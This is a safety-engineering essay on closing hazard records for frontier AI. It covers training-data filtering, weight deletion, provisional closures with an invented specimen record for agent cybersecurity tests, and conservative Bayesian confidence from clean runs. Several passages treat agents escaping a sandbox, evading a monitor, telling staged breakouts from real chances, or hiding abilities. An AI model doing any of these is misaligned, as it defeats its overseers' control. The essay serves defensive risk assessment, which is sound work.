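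By December 1, OpenAI had proposed that every developer be required to show adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set level of ability. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants to base those levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Developers across the industry would then have a common trigger for deciding again whether to accept a risk. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 left its weights unchanged. Perplexity would have missed that gain too, so the earlier acceptance would have stayed in force in a log based on perplexity alone.

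## Permanent and provisional forms of closure

Eliminating a hazard is the only form of closure that lasts without monitoring. A frontier AI developer could try to eliminate a hazard by removing dangerous material from the training data, withdrawing the model or not building it. If none of these works, the developer can close the hazard's record only provisionally, for one configuration and a stated period.

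### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Feakins and colleagues put eliminating hazards first in risk management, but say the complexity of frontier AI may often rule it out. Filling a hydraulic system with a fluid that cannot burn eliminates the hazard of the fluid catching fire. The nearest AI equivalent would be a model that never learned anything dangerous.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a model for biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filter searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". Its strictest version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 percent of the text. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a small language model and kept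 those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models on related but harmless biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack, but the filtered models still resisted it substantially after 10,000 steps.

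That attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could cheaply run it for longer. They think good training text would be harder to get, because the dataset they used and its accompanying test cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made such passages less useful. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

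Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes found their models easier to manipulate afterward. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text. Their models had only 6.9 billion weights, so the experiment could not test whether a frontier model could work out a missing fact from ordinary biology.

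As with the hydraulic hose, whether the condition can be removed depends on how it is recorded. A good filter might come close to removing the condition if it is recorded as "the weights contain detailed knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen". But if it is recorded as "the model can help someone enhance a pathogen", the condition remains whenever the user can supply the missing text. Filtering is therefore a design change that reduces risk, one step below elimination in the standard's order of preference.

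### Withdrawing a model or not building it

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can eliminate the hazards of operating it by shutting it down and deleting every copy of the weights. The records for those hazards can then go to level F. Ending customers' access is not enough, because an employee could restart a stored copy. The developer should therefore record the hazards as "eliminated by deletion of the weights and all backups" instead of "withdrawn".

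Deleting a model does not undo what it has already done. Flawed code it wrote may still be running at a customer's site, and someone may have saved instructions it gave for making a toxin. Those hazards need separate records.

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, because it does not know who has copied them and cannot reach the copies. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, also says that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Neither taking down the download page nor setting an expiry date on the risk acceptance would affect people who already have the weights. A developer can therefore prevent exposure only before publication.

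If a developer never builds a model, the model's hazards never exist. This is the most complete form of elimination, but it covers only one developer's system. Another company may build a similar model, and O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. The decision not to build also lasts only as long as the company's managers keep to it.

A narrower form of elimination is to build the model but not the dangerous setup, such as the route to the internet in the worked record for AI agents. If the developer moves its cybersecurity tests to a physically separate network, an inspector can confirm that the route no longer exists, and the record can go to level F for that network. The separate record for the model's disposition to exceed its limits stays open. This is probably the most practical kind of elimination for AI, because engineers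 can understand a network much better than they can a set of weights.

### What a provisional closure has to state

Many hazards will remain, because a useful agent often needs internet access and a useful model needs knowledge. For these hazards, a developer can combine verified controls with a signed risk acceptance and set conditions under which both lapse.

A provisional closure needs a named configuration, a list of permitted uses, an expiry date, monitoring, triggers for reopening and an owner who must act when a trigger occurs. MIL-STD-882E already requires a configuration, continued tracking and a new acceptance when the risk turns out to be higher, but not an expiry date. An AI developer needs one because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of an unchanged model.

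This invented statement would close the record for agents in cybersecurity tests, assuming that the developer keeps the internet connection:

> **Status:** Provisionally closed on January 11, 2027.<br>
> **Hazard:** Agents skilled at exploiting software run with reduced safeguards on infrastructure with a route to the internet.<br>
> **Configuration:** Weights 4.2; system prompt 9; command line and code editor; monitor 3; at most 50 million tokens per run; evaluation network as inspected on January 6.<br>
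> **Permitted use:** Cybersecurity tests by the evaluation team.<br>
> **Evidence:** Inspectors found single-use credentials and the monitor on every test server. The monitor halted all 3,000 staged breakouts on the attached list.<br>
> **Risk:** 1D, Serious, at 1 breach in 2,000 campaigns. The team assumes that agents try to escape in 1 campaign in 20 and that the monitor misses 1 real attempt in 100.<br>
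> **Acceptance:** The head of research accepted the risk on January 8, after a representative of outside network operators concurred.<br>
> **Expiry:** April 10, 2027, or after 40 campaigns, whichever comes first.<br>
> **Monitoring:** Automatic alerts at all hours; weekly review by the owner.<br>
> **Reopening:** The closure lapses if anyone changes the configuration, if an agent gets past any network control, if the monitor stops for ten minutes, or if a new elicitation method raises the model's score on the reference test by 10 points. All runs then stop until someone accepts the risk again.<br>
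> **Owner:** Head of evaluation infrastructure.

The staged breakouts support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but the team assumes a rate ten times higher because real agents may use methods not on the list. There is a limit of 40 campaigns because exposure depends on how much the team tests, and a busy team could run a year's worth by April. An agent that gets past one control reopens the record even if another control stops it.

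The hardest part to arrange in practice would be the concurrence, since no body currently represents outside network operators.

### What a clean record is worth

If the 40 campaigns pass without a breach, the developer will want to renew the closure and will have to decide how much those campaigns should count.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability given to each possibility before seeing the evidence, and updates it using the evidence. A full prior for a failure rate would assign a probability to every possible rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need only the probability t that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. They assume the worst about everything else, an approach known as conservative Bayesian inference.

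A system without a fault never fails. A system with one fails on each use with some unknown probability q. Before any use, the chance of n uses without a failure is therefore t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of n + m such uses is the same expression with n + m in place of n. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failure-free uses after n have gone well:

[t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ]

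Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result, which lies between the extremes. If q were close to 1, a faulty system would have failed already, so a clean record would show that there was no fault. If q were close to 0, even a faulty system would probably keep working. The worst case is a fault that causes failures rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to appear soon. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a more complicated set of beliefs about q cannot give a lower result.

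When the future period is as long as the past one, m equals n. With x = (1 − q)ⁿ, the expression becomes [t + (1 − t)x²] / [t + (1 − t)x]. At t = 0.9, its minimum is at x ≈ 0.49, so the chance of another equally long period without a failure is at least 97.4 percent. At t = 0.5, the minimum is at x ≈ 0.41, and the chance is at least 82.8 percent. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, as in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, would give another failure-free period of that length only an even chance.

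Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this into a rule for deciding how far ahead to trust a system. They call the limit the confidence horizon. The table shows the prior confidence that an assessor needs in order to be 95 percent sure of no mishap over various horizons:

| Future use, as a multiple of past failure-free use | Prior confidence needed that there is no fault |
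|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7 percent |
| 0.2 | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 72 percent |
| 1 | 82 percent |
| 5 | 92 percent |
| 100 | 95 percent |

A developer with weak prior confidence can therefore still justify a short closure. For the longest closures in the table, the clean record adds almost no confidence, so nearly all of it has to come from what the developer knew beforehand.

In the specimen, 40 clean campaigns and a prior of 90 percent put the chance of a breach in the next campaign at just under 1 in 1,000, which is consistent with code 1D. With a prior of 50 percent, the same campaigns put the chance at about 1 in 146, which is code 1C, a High risk. The team would then need about 280 clean campaigns to support 1D from the operating record alone.

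The result depends heavily on the prior probability that the system has no fault, so the developer has to defend that prior. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of having no fault is plausible for very simple systems, such as a safety monitor that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but generally not for complex software built on machine learning. A developer might defend a prior of 90 percent for a mechanism that issues single-use credentials, but could hardly do so for refusal training, which is already known to fail sometimes.

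For complex systems, the assessor can instead state a probability that the failure rate is below some small figure, for example 1 in 1,000. The method then never predicts a rate below that figure, even after a billion uses without a failure. To support a lower figure, the developer needs other evidence, such as analysis of the design.

### Growing use

The confidence horizon is measured in use, so it covers less calendar time when use grows. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which past use supports confidence in five times as much future use. With a constant number of vehicles, two months without a mishap cover the next ten months. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a year without a mishap covers only about another year and a half.

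AI use can grow much faster. Suppose 1,000 people test a model for two months without a mishap, and the developer can justify the same factor of five. The closure then covers another 10,000 person-months of use. If the developer releases the model, a million people using it equally heavily will reach that limit in about seven hours.

A closure that expires on a date alone would miss this, which is why the specimen also limits the number of campaigns.

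### When the record stops counting

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. New weights reset n to zero, which lowers the guaranteed chance of avoiding a mishap over the next period to t. At t = 0.9, that chance drops from 97.4 to 90 percent, and the developer also has to show that 90 percent is a fair prior for the new version.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a paper from August 2026, describes extensions that use a system's safe operation before such a change to support claims about the system afterward. Some of them require reasons to believe that the change was an improvement. An AI developer would find that hard to show, because further training can make a model better at one task and more likely to exceed its limits in another.

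Changed use causes a similar problem even if the weights stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer of driving to predict safety in winter, and the same warning applies to using text-only sessions to predict what a model will do with a command line. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim that a component has no faults can still hold when some kinds of request become more or less frequent, but only if the range of requests and the correct responses stay the same.

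The formula also treats uses as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when one success makes the next more likely. A cautious assessor who allows for this may become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate, because a very long streak may be due to similar runs rather than a reliable system. Repeating nearly identical test campaigns would make that explanation more plausible.

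Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that a single mishap removes the guarantee because it proves a fault exists, so the prediction can no longer rely on the possibility that the system is fault-free. If the assessor has stated no other beliefs, the worst case is a system that nearly always fails, and the guaranteed chance of future success falls to zero however many successes came before. To restore the guarantee, the assessor needs additional evidence that even a faulty system would rarely fail.

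The rule for reopening a record should say that an old failure still counts after the repair. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the old results and start again. In one of their examples, an assessor who begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 clean uses to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also be clean. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229. A conservative version of the same calculation requires 46,861 uses without a failure and 52,320 with one.

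### Keeping the argument up to date

A developer can reopen a record promptly only if it knows which facts the closure depends on. Engineers revise a dynamic safety case as evidence arrives from use, instead of filing it when the system ships. Bishop and colleagues note that UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, takes this approach. Feakins and colleagues regard the approach as ordinary practice in safety engineering.

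The details are less settled for frontier AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as one of the questions that still needed research.

One useful tool is the defeater, a reason why an argument might fail. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed that engineers search for defeaters systematically while building a case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it.

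*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. A safety case is incomplete until engineers have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. New defeaters can appear after deployment, so the paper also proposes a way to decide which to investigate first.

A refuted defeater can become relevant again when circumstances change. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each one, how serious it is and which assumptions the judgment rests on. For the specimen closure, part of that record might look like this:

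| Possible defeater | Kind | Decision | What would revive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has already reached the internet unnoticed | Rebutting | Refuted: network logs show no outside connection | A gap in the logs |
| Real agents will use methods missing from the staged breakouts | Undercutting | Accepted as a doubt; the team assumes ten times as many misses | A new escape method, at this company or another |
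| Agents can tell a staged breakout from a real opportunity | Undercutting | Accepted as a doubt; no figure available | Reasoning about being tested in an agent's chain of thought |

The last column gives reopening triggers that a general rule about "significant changes" would probably miss. If another developer reported a new escape method, the owner could search the log for every closure that relied on nobody having one.

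### A permanent "open, monitored" status

Some developers might prefer never to close an AI hazard and instead label it "open, monitored" for as long as the model exists. This label would be honest, since nobody would take it to mean that the hazard had been eliminated, and it would suit a system whose abilities people are still discovering.

The weakness of keeping a hazard record permanently open is that nobody has to act on it. The shuttle and the Nimrod both kept flying with open entries. If every record for a model is permanently open, people can no longer use the label to identify which hazards need work. Monitoring also produces reports without requiring anyone to stop operating the system.

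If its owner does nothing, a provisional closure expires and the exposure has to end, whereas a system with an "open, monitored" hazard keeps running. A developer could give the open status an expiry date, a signed acceptance and a rule for stopping, but it would then be equivalent to a provisional closure.

Renewal can become a habit too, and a manager who signs the same form every three months may stop reading it. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, as would having someone outside the project choose which defeaters to re-examine.

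A hazard is better left open while engineers still have useful work to do on it, or when nobody can state its risk well enough for an authority to accept it. In the second case, though, MIL-STD-882E would not allow exposure to begin.

### When nobody can learn from the first mishap

Provisional closure assumes that people can correct a mistake. The main objection is that they can do so only if the first mishap is survivable and someone notices it. After a fire on one transport aircraft, the program office can ground the other 199. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions of people, reopening the hazard record would achieve very little. If the developer never learned that a user had obtained the instructions from the model, no one would reopen the record.

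Conservative Bayesian inference supports the objection. As the future period becomes much longer than the past one, the guaranteed chance of avoiding a mishap falls toward t, the initial confidence that no fault exists. At t = 0.9, the method cannot rule out a 10 percent chance of an eventual mishap, which may be tolerable for a server outage. But to keep the lifetime chance of an unsurvivable mishap below one in a million by this method, a developer would have to be 99.9999 percent sure that no fault existed, and no practical amount of safe use would make up for lower confidence.

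Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity infinite. They suggest using a British principle, under which a risk owner reduces risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm were infinite, no finite cost would be disproportionate, so the principle helps only once someone has put a limit on the harm.

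Serious mishaps usually have precursors. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) notes that monitoring normally looks for near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are more common and do less harm, so a developer who tracks them can reopen a hazard record before anyone is hurt. Tracking them also makes a history without accidents more informative. After 40 campaigns without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is still about 7 percent at 95 percent confidence. If no agent got past a single network control in those campaigns, and only 1 such bypass in 50 leads to a breach, the bound falls to about 0.14 percent. The developer would have to justify the figure of 1 in 50.

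A precursor prevents a mishap only if someone responds to it. The Hugging Face breach and the loss of Challenger both had precursors and still happened. Having the closure lapse automatically makes a response more likely.

Some mishaps may have no visible precursor. A single conversation could give a skilled person the one missing step for a weapon. A model hiding its abilities might also avoid small violations that would give it away. When other people run published weights, the developer sees neither the near misses nor the mishaps.

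The other reply is to expose people in stages. In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper, a company starts out 80 percent confident in its autonomous vehicle and wants a 90 percent chance of no mishap in the next period. It may then plan for three times as much driving as it has completed safely. It runs one vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After those three months it has 13 vehicle-months of safe driving, enough to justify running the nine vehicles for about another four months.

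An AI developer could similarly begin with a few vetted users, no internet access and a small token budget, then relax one limit at a time. If something went wrong early, fewer people would be exposed and the agent could reach less.

Staging does not remove the risk of the first stage, which has to be accepted entirely on prior confidence. At a workshop, Strigini (2025) illustrated the problem with hypothetical airliners. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified models have at most 1 accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent have 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and making the good models safer would hardly reduce it. Only experience can show which kind a new model is, and that experience has to come from flights carrying the first passengers.

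Small release stages can also fail to reveal the danger at all. A few vetted users are unlikely to include a terrorist, so a first month without incidents gives little evidence about the safety of the public release. For some kinds of misuse, a single user is enough to cause the full harm.

Both replies therefore work best for hazards like the one in the specimen, where agents have to pass several controls and leave traces as they do. When the first mishap could be impossible to survive or detect, the protection has to be in place before the first use, and engineers have to be able to verify it without waiting for a failure. One example is the absence of any route to the thing at risk.
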